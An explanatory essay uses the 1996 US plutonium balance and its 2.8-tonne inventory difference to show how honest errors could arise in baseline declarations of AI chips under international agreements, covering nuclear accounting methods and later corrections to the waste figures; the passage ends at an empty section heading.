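# How Wrong Can an Honest Inventory Be? The 1996 US Plutonium Balance and the Counting of AI Chips

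## What is a baseline declaration, and how can an honest one be wrong?

A baseline declaration is a country's first statement, under an agreement, of what it holds. Inspectors verify it as far as they can and then check later changes against it. Governments have made such declarations for missiles and nuclear material, and researchers have more recently proposed them for the specialised computer chips used to train and run artificial intelligence (AI). A declaration can be wrong because a government lies. It can also be wrong because a clerk miscounts, an instrument reads low, or a ministry does not know about a storeroom. Mistakes of this sort are honest error, meaning an unintended difference between what a government declares and what is in its territory. Large gaps can appear even where nobody has shown any cheating. In 1996, for example, the U.S. Department of Energy reported that its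 records showed 2.8 tonnes more plutonium than its measured stock.

The most familiar nuclear example comes from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Each of these countries must send the agency an "initial report" on all the nuclear material its inspection agreement covers. The report is due within 30 days of the end of the month in which the agreement enters into force. The IAEA uses it to draw up a single inventory for the country, which it keeps current from later reports and its own checks. Its inspectors may go to any location where the initial report indicates there is nuclear material.

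Plutonium is a metal that forms in nuclear reactors when uranium absorbs neutrons, and it can fuel a bomb. The IAEA defines a "significant quantity" as roughly the amount of material at which it can no longer rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive. For plutonium this is 8 kg, which allows for losses during manufacture. The agency estimates that a country starting with plutonium metal could finish the metal parts of a weapon in seven to ten days, if its workshops already existed and had tested their methods. A few kilograms therefore matter, even in a country that holds many tonnes.

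An AI chip is a processor suited to the very large calculations behind AI systems. Developers use large numbers of them to do research, train models and run those models for customers, according to *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. One chip poses no threat by itself, so the case for counting chips rests on what thousands can do together. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) argue that governments may want shared rules on the most powerful systems, for instance to keep those systems from helping people build weapons of mass destruction, but will hesitate to restrain themselves unless they can check that rivals do the same. Training such systems and running them at scale occupies thousands of high-end chips for months, so inspectors have something physical to look for.

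### What a chip declaration would list

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, sketched a possible declaration of chips. Under this hypothetical agreement, each country would notify an international organisation of the existence, location, technical specifications and unique identifier of every cutting-edge AI chip on its territory, and would keep the list up to date. Each country would also list the machines that make the chips. The most powerful chips would be allowed only in factories, data centres, storage sites and facilities that destroy old chips, or in transit between them for a limited time. Baker offered the scheme to show that inspectors could verify such declarations mostly with methods they already use on nuclear material, but did not recommend adopting it. Baker also left open exactly which chips it should cover.

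One line of such a declaration might list 8,000 chips of a named model, their serial numbers, the company that owns them and the address of the data centre. The owner should be recorded because most leading AI developers do not own the chips they use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, but rent them from cloud companies. A government that collects declarations from both cloud companies and developers could count the same chips twice. If it asks developers only about the chips they own, it will miss most of the chips they use.

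Chips also differ greatly in power, so a bare count is a poor measure of what a country can do with them. Analysts therefore use the H100-equivalent, a unit based on Nvidia's H100 chip. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* divides a chip's theoretical number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's figure, 1,979 trillion. A thousand chips rated at twice that speed make 2,000 H100-equivalents, and a thousand rated at a quarter of it make 250. A declaration can therefore have the right number of chips but the wrong amount of computing power. If a clerk records the thousand slower chips as the faster model, the count is still correct, but the computing power is overstated by 1,750 H100-equivalents.

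Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that the worldwide stock of AI chips exceeded 15 million H100-equivalents, a figure that accompanied its *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* noted that the figure is based on financial reports and analysts' estimates. It is an outsider's estimate of what manufacturers have sold or delivered, whereas a baseline declaration would have to state where the chips are now.

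### Correctness and completeness

Inspectors check whether a declaration is correct, meaning that it accurately describes what it lists, and complete, meaning that it lists everything it should. The IAEA (2013) reported to its governing board that it has the right and the obligation to verify both together. Checking correctness helps inspectors determine whether a country has diverted material from its declared activities, while checking completeness helps them determine whether it has activities that it never declared.

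Correctness and completeness are separate tests, and a declaration can pass one and fail the other. Suppose a country lists 10,000 chips in three data centres, and inspectors find all of them in place with the right serial numbers. If a university also has 400 chips that nobody reported, the declaration is correct but incomplete. If the country reports the university's chips too but gives the wrong model for 1,000 of the others, the declaration is complete but partly incorrect.

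Some errors look like both kinds of failure. If a company moves 200 chips from one city to another and forgets to update its records, inspectors will find 200 chips missing in the first city and 200 undeclared chips in the second. The national total is still correct, but until someone matches the serial numbers, the undeclared chips will look much like a hidden stock.

Correctness and completeness require different checks. To check correctness, inspectors in Baker's scheme would pick serial numbers at random from the list and ask the operator to produce those chips. This cannot reveal an omission, however large the sample, because a chip missing from the list cannot be selected. To check completeness, they would have to count what is in the server rooms, inspect rooms that supposedly hold no chips, study satellite images and track purchases of data-centre equipment.

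For decades nuclear inspectors concentrated on whether a country's declaration was correct, which is easier to test than whether it was complete. Richard Hooper, who managed the reform of the system in the 1990s, recalled in an article for the IAEA (2003) that the agency used to verify the correctness of a country's initial report and tacitly assume that it was complete. The discovery of a secret weapons programme in Iraq in the early 1990s showed how much inspectors could miss by assuming this. In 1991 the agency's board asked for a check on the completeness of South Africa's initial report, and such checks then became routine. Inspectors study the operating histories of plants, compare the declared amounts with other information, and try to resolve each inconsistency. South Africa co-operated closely through a long and difficult process that ended successfully. North Korea co-operated less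 and less as problems surfaced, and in 2003 the agency still could not draw a conclusion about its report. In Hooper's account, inspectors doing this work may need to see people and places that the country has no legal duty to show them. A government with nothing to hide can therefore leave its declaration in doubt by refusing access that it is not obliged to give.

### How a gap appears when nothing has gone

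Nuclear accountants test their records with a simple balance:

opening stock + receipts − removals = book inventory

book inventory − physical inventory = inventory difference

The book inventory is the amount that should be present according to the records, and the physical inventory is the amount that staff find by counting or measuring. The inventory difference is the book inventory minus the physical inventory, so it is positive when staff find less than the records show. International inspectors call it "material unaccounted for", or MUF, as American accountants did before 1978.

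A hypothetical plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium and receives another 40 kg. During the year, it buries contaminated scrap in a trench inside its fence. The scrap contains 10 kg of plutonium, but the staff record 8 kg because plutonium spread thinly through mixed rubbish is hard to measure.

| | In the books (kg) | In fact (kg) |
|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | 100 | 100 |
| Receipts | 40 | 40 |
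| Removals to waste | 8 | 10 |
| Closing stock | 132 | 130 |

At the end of the year the staff measure their stock, find 130 kg and report an inventory difference of 2 kg. The missing 2 kg is still on the site, in the trench, in drums whose labels understate their contents. An error of this size would be ordinary, since the staff understated the waste by 20% and the IAEA's standard for measurement uncertainty at a separate waste store is 25%. The standard for a plant that extracts plutonium from used fuel is 1%. The U.S. Department of Energy includes waste measurement among its explanations for inventory differences, along with material stuck inside equipment, unmeasured spills and recording errors.

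An error in the opening stock would also distort the balance. If the plant had wrongly declared 105 kg, the difference at the end of the year would have been 7 kg, and 5 kg of that would have looked like a loss during the year although it came from the first entry in the ledger. By contrast, if a forgotten can holds 3 kg and nobody counts it at the start or the end of the year, it is missing from both sides of the sum and the difference stays at 2 kg. A balance can therefore expose an incorrect entry but not material that nobody ever recorded or measured, so a country whose books close perfectly may still have made an incomplete declaration.

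### Errors that cancel and errors that add up

How much small errors matter depends on whether they point the same way. Random error scatters measurements on both sides of the true value. A systematic error, or bias, shifts a whole series of measurements in the same direction, as a badly calibrated scale does. Averaging repeated measurements reduces random error but not bias.

Suppose the invented plant buries 10 kg of plutonium every year. If its waste measurements are off by about 2 kg a year at random, some years will be too high and others too low, so the errors partly cancel. Independent errors of typical size *s* combine over *n* years to a typical total of *s* × √*n*, which after ten years is about 6 kg in either direction. The total error still grows, but more slowly than the amount measured. If the instrument instead reads 2 kg low every year, the total error is *n* × 2 kg, which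 after ten years is 20 kg, or two and a half significant quantities.

Staff can look for bias by measuring a standard whose contents they already know, then correct their results, but some unknown bias usually remains. The IAEA excludes plain mistakes, such as a miscopied number, when it calculates measurement uncertainty, so the margin of error on a nuclear account doesn't cover them.

### Why chips are different, and how far

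Plutonium in a processing plant is powder, solution or scrap, so the operator has to weigh it, sample it and estimate the rest, which is called bulk accounting. Item accounting applies to separate objects that people can count and number, such as the fuel assemblies at most reactors. The IAEA expects some inventory difference in a bulk plant, because measurement is never exact, but none where the operator handles only intact items. A difference there points to a problem, such as an accounting mistake, that someone should investigate.

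Chips are discrete items that don't dissolve or stick to the inside of a pipe, so the main source of trouble in the plutonium accounts has no direct counterpart. An honest chip declaration can still contain errors. A standard of zero error suits a site where one operator already has a numbered list and controls what enters and leaves, but a country making its first declaration would be merging the records of many companies, universities and government bodies, some of which have never had a reason to track individual chips. The likely errors are the mistakes that nuclear statisticians set aside: forgotten storerooms, double entries, out-of-date addresses, wrong model names and shipments in transit on the day of the count.

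Bias also remains, but it comes from the instructions rather than the measuring instrument. If a national form leaves it unclear whether to include spare chips still in their boxes, hundreds of data centres may leave them out, and every omission will lower the total. Two careful officials who read the definition of a covered chip differently would also arrive at different totals, even if both counted correctly.

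Inspectors would see all these errors without knowing their cause. Baker and colleagues caution that methods based on random sampling and approximation may make it hard to tell small violations from statistical noise. Their scheme therefore aims to detect "many" chips in undeclared places and tolerates some margin below that. They warn that margins that look acceptable individually can add up to too much. The margin is hard to set because without one, every forgotten storeroom would lead to an accusation, but a generous one would let a dishonest government hide significant computing power. To set it sensibly, the parties need to know how much error to expect in an honest government's first declaration before they suspect anyone.

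## What did the United States report about its plutonium in 1996?

In February 1996 the U.S. government published an account of the plutonium it had made, bought, used up and thrown away since 1944. In *Plutonium: The First 50 Years*, the Department of Energy put the stock at 99.5 tonnes on 30 September 1994 and the accumulated inventory difference at 2.8 tonnes. No agreement required the account, but people often called it "the 1994 declaration", according to the department's 2012 update, *The United States Plutonium Balance, 1944–2009*.

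The 1996 report grew out of a policy of openness after the Cold War. In December 1993 the Department of Energy declassified the size of its plutonium stocks at eight locations, 33.5 tonnes in all. Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary held a second press conference on 27 June 1994 and released fact sheets on 119 more declassification decisions, according to *DOE Hears Calls for Openness Loud and Clear*, an article from the Federation of American Scientists. That day the department gave a first figure for the accumulated inventory difference, 2,735.8 kg, and O'Leary promised to publish more.

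The plutonium in weapons was the largest part of the inventory still secret. TIME's *Informed Sources* (1994) reported that in January 1994 the Defense Department was refusing to tell O'Leary exactly how much its weapons contained. The 1996 account disclosed 66.1 tonnes in the weapons stockpile and at Pantex, the Texas plant that assembles and dismantles warheads. One ministry can therefore delay another's declaration even when neither means to deceive a foreign government.

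Twenty months passed between O'Leary's promise and publication. A country joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty has about one month to send in its initial report. The comparison is a little unfair, because the department also had to review each release for secrets and consult other agencies. Still, the twenty months give some idea of how long a large nuclear state may need to assemble its own history.

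### The records behind the figures

Almost all the data came from the Nuclear Materials Management and Safeguards System, the national database of nuclear material. Where the database had gaps, the Department of Energy used historical reports and memoranda. The oldest paper records dated from the early 1940s, and regular electronic data began only in the late 1960s.

The government typically records hundreds of thousands of plutonium transactions a year. It first automated the accounts in 1969, and many of the earlier records survive only as summaries. An auditor can add up the summaries again but cannot trace a suspicious total back to the shipment or weighing that produced it. The department warned that it might revise the figures if more detailed data turned up.

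### The balance

The Department of Energy set out the whole account in tonnes:

| Entry | Tonnes |
|---|---|
| Made in government production reactors | 103.4 |
| Made in other government reactors | 0.6 |
| Received from foreign countries | 5.7 |
| Received from U.S. industry | 1.7 |
| Total acquired | 111.4 |
| Used in nuclear tests and in wartime | 3.4 |
| Written off to waste as normal operating losses | 3.4 |
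| Inventory differences | 2.8 |
| Split or turned into other elements in reactors | 1.2 |
| Radioactive decay and other removals | 0.4 |
| Sent to foreign countries | 0.7 |
| Sent to U.S. industry | 0.1 |
| Total removed | 12.0 |
| Classified transactions and rounding | 0.1 |
| Stock on 30 September 1994 | 99.5 |

Fourteen production reactors supplied most of the plutonium. Nine at Hanford, in Washington State, made 67.4 tonnes and five at Savannah River, in South Carolina, made 36.1 tonnes, according to the Department of Energy's *Plutonium Acquisitions* chapter. Britain supplied 5.4 tonnes in exchange for tritium and highly enriched uranium. Normal operating losses, which are subtracted from the total, are plutonium that staff deliberately sent to waste because they could not recover it at reasonable cost.

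Subtracting 12.0 from 111.4 gives 99.4 tonnes, a tenth of a tonne less than the reported stock. The Department of Energy attributed the difference to rounding and to transactions that were still secret, including exchanges of plutonium with foreign governments under military agreements. In *U.S. Inventories of Nuclear Weapons and Weapon-Usable Fissile Material* (1996), Thomas Cochran of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, inferred that Britain had shipped plutonium to the United States in the 1980s for blending into weapon-grade material, probably less than three tonnes in total, and that the United States had kept less than 100 kg of it. If so, an amount of plutonium comparable to the entire inventory difference could have passed through the country and changed the stock by too little to distinguish from rounding.

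The Department of Energy also left out losses by the Defense Department, which were still secret, and privately owned plutonium, including the plutonium in used fuel from commercial power stations. The stock excludes plutonium in waste too, because the department stopped counting material once it went into a burial ground, a settling pond or a waste tank. The 99.5 tonnes is therefore the amount under nuclear accounting and security, and the amount physically in the country was larger.

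The department calculated some lines of the balance instead of measuring them, including the loss to radioactive decay. Cochran recalculated that loss from assumed average compositions and got 0.346 tonnes, compared with the department's 0.4. The department rounded to the nearest tenth of a tonne, so the two results may differ by only a few kilograms.

### How 2.8 tonnes accumulated

The 2.8 tonnes is the sum of many small differences that staff recorded at individual sites over five decades, not the shortfall from a single count of all 111.4 tonnes. After each inventory, staff entered the difference and adjusted the books to match the measurement, so the next period began with the amount they had actually found. Inventory differences therefore appear among the removals, even though nobody knowingly removed anything.

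The sum is also a net figure. The Department of Energy's *Semi-Annual Report on Strategic Special Nuclear Material Inventory Differences* (1980) explains that the published differences combine gains and losses. In June 1980, the inventory at Rocky Flats, a plant near Denver that made plutonium parts for weapons, showed a large shortage, and someone alleged that weapon-grade material was missing. *Alleged Missing Nuclear Material From DOE's Rocky Flats Weapons Production Plant* (1980), a report by the General Accounting Office, which audited the government for Congress, says that staff had measured some material badly and had overlooked plutonium that later turned up in waste drums and processing moulds. The July inventory showed a gain that offset the shortage. Such errors nearly cancel out in a fifty-year total, so 2.8 tonnes understates how often and by how much the books and the measurements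 disagreed.

The national balance therefore had to close. Excluding inventory differences, known removals total 9.2 tonnes, which leaves a book inventory of 102.2 tonnes. The measured stock was 99.5 tonnes, which is 2.7 tonnes less, or 2.8 after the adjustment for secret transactions and rounding. Accountants enter that difference as a removal, so the two sides agree whatever caused the gap.

If an archivist had found papers for a forgotten waste shipment containing 0.5 tonnes of plutonium, the waste line would have risen to 3.9 tonnes and the inventory difference would have fallen to 2.3, but the stock would still have been 99.5. If the archivist had instead found that the reactors made 0.5 tonnes less than recorded, acquisitions and the inventory difference would both have fallen by that amount, again with no effect on the stock. If a thief had taken 0.5 tonnes, the published table would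 be exactly as it is. A closed balance rules out an addition error, but it cannot be used to determine which of these events occurred. That requires a second, independent measurement of one of the lines, such as the separate waste ledgers that the department kept for environmental purposes.

The size of the gap also depends on where accountants record an error. The first record of newly made plutonium could be a calculation of what a reactor should have produced. Chemical plants then dissolved the fuel, extracted the plutonium and measured it. In some years the Department of Energy corrected the earlier production figures to match what the chemical plants had recovered. These corrections changed the reported production, so the errors they fixed were not counted as inventory differences.

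### From "material unaccounted for" to "inventory difference"

American accountants at various times included routine losses to waste, accidental losses and samples removed for quality control in MUF, the older name for the inventory difference. By 1996 the Department of Energy had spent about a decade revising most of the historical data to exclude such losses. A MUF figure reported in the 1960s and an inventory difference reported in the 1990s may therefore measure different things, even for the same plant and year.

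The government adopted the new name when it published the figures. After the National Security Council decided that MUF data could be released, the department's predecessor, the Energy Research and Development Administration, issued a historical report on "inventory differences" in August 1977. Its figures differed from those that officials had formally given to Congress and its auditors, and GAO's *Reconciliation of Special Nuclear Material Unaccounted For* (1978) examined the discrepancy. The new name suited the department's argument, since "unaccounted for" sounds like a loss. It is also more accurate, because an inventory difference is only the result of a subtraction and can arise without any material leaving the building.

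Reports for six-month periods followed from January 1978, but they were incomplete. To protect information about weapons, the 1980 edition omitted Rocky Flats, which turned out to have one of the two largest gaps in the country.

### Where the gap arose

Figures in the 2012 update let us estimate how the 2.8 tonnes divided among the sites. By 2009 the inventory difference was 1.1 tonnes at Hanford and 0.9 at Rocky Flats, after cleanup crews had recovered 0.1 tonnes at Hanford and 0.3 at Rocky Flats. Adding the recovered material back gives about 1.2 tonnes at each site in 1994. The other columns below come from the Department of Energy and its 1996 chapter on removals.

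| Site | Inventory difference (t) | Written off to waste (t) | Stock in 1994 (t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanford | about 1.2 | 1.1 | 11.0 |
| Rocky Flats | about 1.2 | 1.0 | 12.7 |
| All others | about 0.4 | 1.3 | 75.8 |
| Total | 2.8 | 3.4 | 99.5 |

Two sites with less than a quarter of the stock thus accounted for about 85% of the gap. The gap arose mainly where people dissolved, cast, machined and scrapped plutonium. Most of the remaining stock, 66.1 tonnes, was in weapons or at Pantex, where plutonium is in finished parts that staff can count. In the 1980 report, the Pantex contractor had no shortage to explain, because all its material was in weapon parts and staff had accounted for every part. Los Alamos, the weapons laboratory in New Mexico, had to explain differences in processing residues that were hard to measure.

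The national total of 2.8 tonnes equals 2.5% of all the plutonium acquired. It would be a smaller share of all the plutonium the plants handled, because they recovered plutonium from scrap and processed it again. Staff could therefore measure the same kilogram many times, with a new chance of error each time, so 2.5% is not the error rate of a typical measurement.

### The department's seven explanations

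The Department of Energy offered seven explanations for inventory differences. The first was holdup, which is plutonium left in tanks, pipes, drains and ventilation ducts. It is still on the site and in the books, but staff can only estimate the amount unless they take the equipment apart. If they estimate too low, a shortage appears in the inventory until someone cleans out the plant.

Three more explanations concern the difficulty of measuring plutonium that is mixed with other materials. Plutonium comes embedded in ash, sludge, rags, filters or scrap metal, which specialists call the matrix, and the matrix affects instrument readings. The department cited the variety of these materials and the particular difficulty of measuring waste. It also said that no technology existed to measure some material accurately, and in those cases the ledger recorded an estimate.

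The department also listed ordinary statistical variation, which probably explains little of the total. If yearly errors were independent and similar in size, they would have had to be about 400 kg a year nationwide to produce a typical total of 2.8 tonnes after fifty years (400 kg × √50 ≈ 2,800 kg). That is nearly a fifth of the 2,200 kg the government acquired in an average year. A consistent bias of 56 kg a year could have produced the same total. Low readings on waste and holdup would create such a bias, so it is a much more plausible main cause than random variation.

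The list also included accidental spills. The accounts already had a separate entry for accidental losses, which totaled 4.5 kg over fifty years, so the inventory difference would include only plutonium from spills that nobody measured. The department did not estimate that amount.

Recording, reporting and rounding errors were last on the list, and the published accounts contain examples. In its 2012 update, the Department of Energy swapped two of the 1996 figures, listing 0.1 tonnes as sent to foreign countries by 1994 and 0.7 tonnes as sent to U.S. industry. The 1996 version must be the right one, since its list of exports by country adds up to about 750 kg. The swap doesn't affect the total, which may be why nobody caught it. Cochran found other errors in 1996. The department had listed 672.6 kg of plutonium in used fuel from commercial reactors, but when Cochran's group asked the three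 main storage sites about it, they gave slightly different values for some entries, and the group could not establish where some of the fuel was stored. Neither holdup nor a difficult matrix can explain that uncertainty, because used fuel consists of separate objects. The department acknowledged minor errors in its data and was trying to correct them.

The 1996 list omits a cause that the department had named in 1980, inaccurate initial estimates of how much plutonium a reactor had made. If a calculation showed that a reactor had made 100 kg and the fuel held only 97 kg, the books began with 3 kg that never existed.

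All seven causes are real, and several tend to produce an apparent loss. But the department did not say how many kilograms came from holdup, waste, reactor calculations or any of the others. The causes could add up to 2.8 tonnes, but a reader cannot tell whether they did.

### Two arguments against theft

The Department of Energy accepted that a small inventory difference could be due to theft, but gave two reasons for thinking that most of the total gap had other causes. The first was that about 68% of the gap, or 1.9 tonnes, arose before the late 1960s, when reactor calculations and measuring techniques were less accurate.

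One would expect this timing if poor measurement caused the gap. The evidence would be stronger if the department had compared the gap with the amount of plutonium handled in each period, because the early decades were also busy. Six of the fourteen production reactors had shut down by the end of February 1968. Handling less plutonium produces smaller differences even with the same instruments, so some of the improvement may not reflect better accuracy. Poor measurement also makes theft easier to hide, and many detailed records from the early years no longer exist. The remaining 32%, about 0.9 tonnes, arose in the period of better instruments and computer records, so poor early measurement does not explain it.

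The second argument was that the contractors at the sites with the highest throughput also had the largest inventory differences. Measurement errors should grow with the amount of material processed, and a gap concentrated at a storage site with little activity would have been far more suspicious. But the pattern holds only roughly. Savannah River made more than half as much plutonium as Hanford, yet it and all the other sites except Hanford and Rocky Flats had a combined gap of only about 0.4 tonnes, a third of Hanford's. Savannah River's later start may explain part of this, since its reactors were not running during the first nine years, when measurement was crudest.

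The pattern does not exclude theft either. A thief who could choose would probably prefer a busy plant, which has more material to take and larger routine errors to hide the loss. Both arguments make it likely that measurement and operations produced most of the 2.8 tonnes, but they provide very little evidence about whether someone took a few kilograms.

On the question of theft, the Department of Energy relied on evidence from outside the ledgers. It said that it and its contractors had always investigated inventory differences, checking for security breaches and signs of insider involvement. Federal law punishes attempts to steal nuclear material and rewards people who report them, and the department wrote in 1996 that no incident involving these laws had ever occurred. In the first decade, the main protection was guards, security clearances and strict control of material. Accounting served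 as a check on these measures, but its accuracy was limited by the instruments of the day.

The Department of Energy had already conceded in its 1980 report that accounting statistics alone cannot show with absolute certainty that no theft has occurred. GAO, Congress's auditor, reviewed the federal plants that extract plutonium from used fuel. *Nuclear Fuel Reprocessing and the Problems of Safeguarding Against the Spread of Nuclear Weapons* went further than the Department, concluding that someone could divert enough material for a nuclear weapon and escape detection for a long time.

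## How much of the 2.8 tonnes was later explained?

In June 2012 the Department of Energy updated its plutonium account with data to 30 September 2009. The inventory difference had fallen from 2.8 tonnes to 2.4 because cleanup crews had recovered 0.4 tonnes. The department also raised its estimate of the plutonium in waste from the 1950s and 1960s. This could account for another 0.8 tonnes, but the department did not yet subtract that amount from the inventory difference. Doing so would leave about 1.6 tonnes unexplained, most of it at Hanford.

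### What cleanup crews found

When crews recovered plutonium that had already been written off as an inventory difference, accountants recorded a gain, which reduced the cumulative gap. Most of the recovered plutonium came from Rocky Flats, where cleanup ended in 2005, and 132 kg came from Hanford.

The recoveries are the best evidence that honest causes produced the gap, since people found the material and measured it. They also show that a guarded site can lose track of 0.4 tonnes, or 50 significant quantities. But they explain only a seventh of the gap, and Rocky Flats has no plutonium left to recover. Its stock had fallen from 12.7 tonnes to zero by 2009, so the 0.9 tonnes still missing from its accounts must be somewhere else, if it ever existed.

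### The waste that Rocky Flats sent to Idaho

The department thinks most of the 0.9 tonnes is in Idaho. From 1954 to 1970 Rocky Flats shipped waste to a federal site there, which buried it. The figure for plutonium in this waste rose from 332.5 kg in the 1996 account to 1,101.2 kg in the 2012 update, an increase of 769 kg. The table gives some of the yearly figures.

| Fiscal year | 1996 account (kg) | 2012 update (kg) | 1996 figure as a share of the 2012 figure |
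|---|---|---|---|
| 1954 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 6% |
| 1957 | 2.3 | 23.3 | 10% |
| 1960 | 4.4 | 70.3 | 6% |
| 1963 | 8.6 | 101.8 | 8% |
| 1966 | 31.9 | 153.2 | 21% |
| 1967 | 72.0 | 58.9 | 122% |
| 1968 | 68.1 | 25.5 | 267% |
| 1969 | 38.9 | 74.0 | 53% |
| 1970 | 38.7 | 94.2 | 41% |
| All 17 years | 332.5 | 1,101.2 | 30% |

The revised figure is higher in 15 of the 17 years, including every year up to 1966. Random errors would have gone in both directions, so this looks like bias. The bias also seems to have shrunk abruptly after 1966. The original records contained only 14% of the revised amount for 1954–1966, but 86% for 1967–1970. The revision lowered the figures for 1967 and 1968, so the analysts did not simply multiply every old number by the same factor.

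The department's main explanation is that staff in the 1950s and 1960s had very limited means of measuring what was in a waste container. Idaho National Engineering Laboratory's *A Comprehensive Inventory of Radiological and Nonradiological Contaminants in Waste* (1995) lists sludge, rags, air filters, lead-lined rubber gloves, graphite moulds, lathes and office furniture among the waste. Plutonium mostly emits alpha particles, which cannot get through the wall of a drum. An instrument outside has to detect weaker signals that can pass through it, and metal or lead in the drum absorbs some of them.

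The plutonium can also be very thinly spread. Waste now counts as "transuranic", the category that requires deep burial, at a concentration equal to 1.6 milligrams of plutonium per kilogram (Alvarez, *Plutonium Wastes from the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Complex*, 2011). A 200 kg drum at that threshold holds about a third of a gram. A small error per drum, if consistent, adds up over thousands of drums.

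The Idaho National Engineering Laboratory calculated the new total from mass balances, not by opening the drums. Crews had dug some up in the 1970s, but the waste was so hazardous that they learned little about its contents. The laboratory instead estimated the plutonium in the waste from what entered a plant and what left it in other forms, a method that tends to count missing plutonium as waste. The close match between the extra 769 kg and the Rocky Flats gap is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, because the method may have produced part of the match.

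The laboratory's best estimate was 1,102 kg and its upper bound was 1,455 kg. At the upper bound, the old records would be about 1,120 kg too low, which is more than the remaining gap at Rocky Flats. The waste could therefore explain the gap, but the estimate is too imprecise to show that it does so exactly.

The laboratory published these figures in August 1995 in a report prepared for the Department of Energy. Six months later, the department published its fifty-year account with the old total of 332.5 kg, and the better number did not appear in the national account until 2012. So a government can declare a figure in good faith even when one of its own laboratories has a better one.

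Even then the correction was only partial. The Department of Energy wrote that the extra 769 kg in Idaho "would be offset" by an equal fall in the Rocky Flats inventory difference. But its balance for 2009 still shows 7.8 tonnes discarded to waste and an inventory difference of 2.4 tonnes. The correction would raise discards to about 8.6 tonnes and lower the inventory difference to about 1.6 tonnes, leaving the stock at 95.4 tonnes.

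### Two ledgers for the same waste

The old waste figures stayed uncorrected for so long partly because the government counted waste twice, for different purposes. Security accountants had recorded 3.4 tonnes of normal operating losses by 1994. Waste managers, who had to judge the danger to people and groundwater, separately estimated that tanks, trenches and burial grounds held 3.9 tonnes of plutonium.

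Both sets of figures were in the same national database. The U.S. Department of Energy explained in an appendix to the 1996 account that it had built the database for security purposes and had seen no need to reconcile the two sets.

About 0.1 tonnes of the difference came from waste that the department had received from outside, including from the Navy and two commercial fuel factories. The other 0.4 tonnes was at Hanford. When sites first reported details of their waste in the early 1970s, most sites' estimates agreed with their recorded losses, but Hanford's 1974 estimate was higher by that amount.

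The department offered two possible reasons. Hanford may have made an accounting error, such as reporting the same plutonium twice, which would explain none of its gap. Or the extra plutonium may really have been in the waste without anyone recording its removal. In that case it had probably shown up as an inventory difference, and it would explain a third of Hanford's gap. Site records were not good enough to show which reason was right. The department used the higher number when it assessed health risks, which is the cautious choice for that purpose.

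Other government databases also gave different totals. Some included every isotope of plutonium, while the national waste figures covered only the fissile kind, mainly plutonium-239. One also combined waste still under guard with waste already buried. Two officials could therefore give different figures for the plutonium in the waste and both be right by their own definitions.

### Why the waste total rose to 9.7 tonnes

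By 2009 the estimate of plutonium in waste had grown from 3.9 tonnes to 9.7. Most of that increase came from new discards rather than corrections to the earlier estimate. During the Cold War, plants had kept scrap and residues to extract the plutonium later. When the government no longer needed it, the sites reclassified the residues as waste and sent much of them to the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, a deep repository in New Mexico. Rocky Flats supplied 3.4 of the 4.4 tonnes of new discards.

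| Cause of the increase | Plutonium (kg) | Could it reduce the gap? |
|---|---|---|
| New discards since 1994 | 4,374 | No, it came from recorded stock |
| Rocky Flats waste buried in Idaho | 769 | Yes |
| New estimates for Hanford's waste tanks | 380 | Possibly |
| Commercial waste site at Hanford, not counted in 1996 | 143 | At most 22 kg |
| Other revisions, net | about 100 | Possibly |
| Total | 5,766 | |

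The remaining 1.4 tonnes came from corrections to old figures and from the addition of the commercial waste site at Hanford, which the department had left out in 1996 because it did not manage the site. Only 22 kg of the plutonium there came from the government. The other 121 kg was never in the government's books, so finding it cannot explain a government shortage.

The update also contains two errors. The department described the Rocky Flats revision as a 330% increase, but the new figure is 331% *of* the old one, an increase of 231%. The swap between plutonium sent abroad and plutonium sent to U.S. industry also carried through to the 2009 column, which lists 0.2 tonnes going abroad and 0.8 to industry instead of the reverse. *Tracking Surplus Plutonium from Weapons to Disposition*, by Allender, Beams and colleagues, reprinted the table with the same mistake, although several of them worked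 for the government or its laboratories. Neither error affects the size of the gap.

### The critics' estimate

Outside critics had questioned the waste figures for years. After questions from the Institute for Energy and Environmental Research, a research group critical of the weapons programme, the U.S. Department of Energy (2000) collected new data on buried transuranic waste. Its field offices rated their confidence in the new data as "generally low to medium", but the department considered the data a major improvement.

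The best-known challenge came from Robert Alvarez, who had advised the Energy Secretary in the 1990s and later joined the Institute for Policy Studies, a Washington think tank. Using the Energy Department's own site studies, he estimated that 12.7 tonnes of plutonium had ended up in waste, more than three times the official 3.4 tonnes.

That comparison makes the official error look larger than it was. Alvarez counted more than 3.7 tonnes of residues that Rocky Flats and Hanford had reclassified since 1996. The original account had not missed those residues, because it included them in the declared stock. The department's later total of 9.7 tonnes is a more relevant comparison, and it is still 3 tonnes lower than Alvarez's.

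If waste already shipped to New Mexico is counted at the site it came from, about 1.5 tonnes of the difference between the two is at Hanford and 1.0 tonne is at Idaho. Much of the Idaho difference is in high-level waste that workers had dried into granules. Alvarez found a figure of 771 kg for this waste in a later environmental study, compared with 72 kg in the 1996 account. The department's revision for Idaho covered only the waste from Rocky Flats.

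*Pu Waste & Hanford* (2010), a post by Page van der Linden on the blog Arms Control Wonk, criticised the study for relying on too many estimates and for treating all buried plutonium as a similar threat to groundwater. The Department of Energy told the blog that it had collected many of the numbers for an environmental review, and that its estimates included "conservative bounds of what the contamination could be". High estimates make sense when the aim is to protect a river, but a high estimate of the plutonium in waste can make missing plutonium seem accounted for.

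Inés Triay, who ran the department's cleanup programme, did not dispute Alvarez's analysis, according to a New York Times article reposted by the Baltimore Nonviolence Center (2010). She said that long-term cleanup decisions would depend on systematic sampling of the waste, which had not yet begun.

In *Two Years After IPS Study Department of Energy Moves to Dispose Plutonium*, the Institute for Policy Studies took credit for making the government revisit its accounts. The timing fits, and the department did name the higher waste estimates as a main reason for the 2012 update. But the largest correction came from the 1995 Idaho study, which was much older than the institute's campaign.

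### Official figures since 2012

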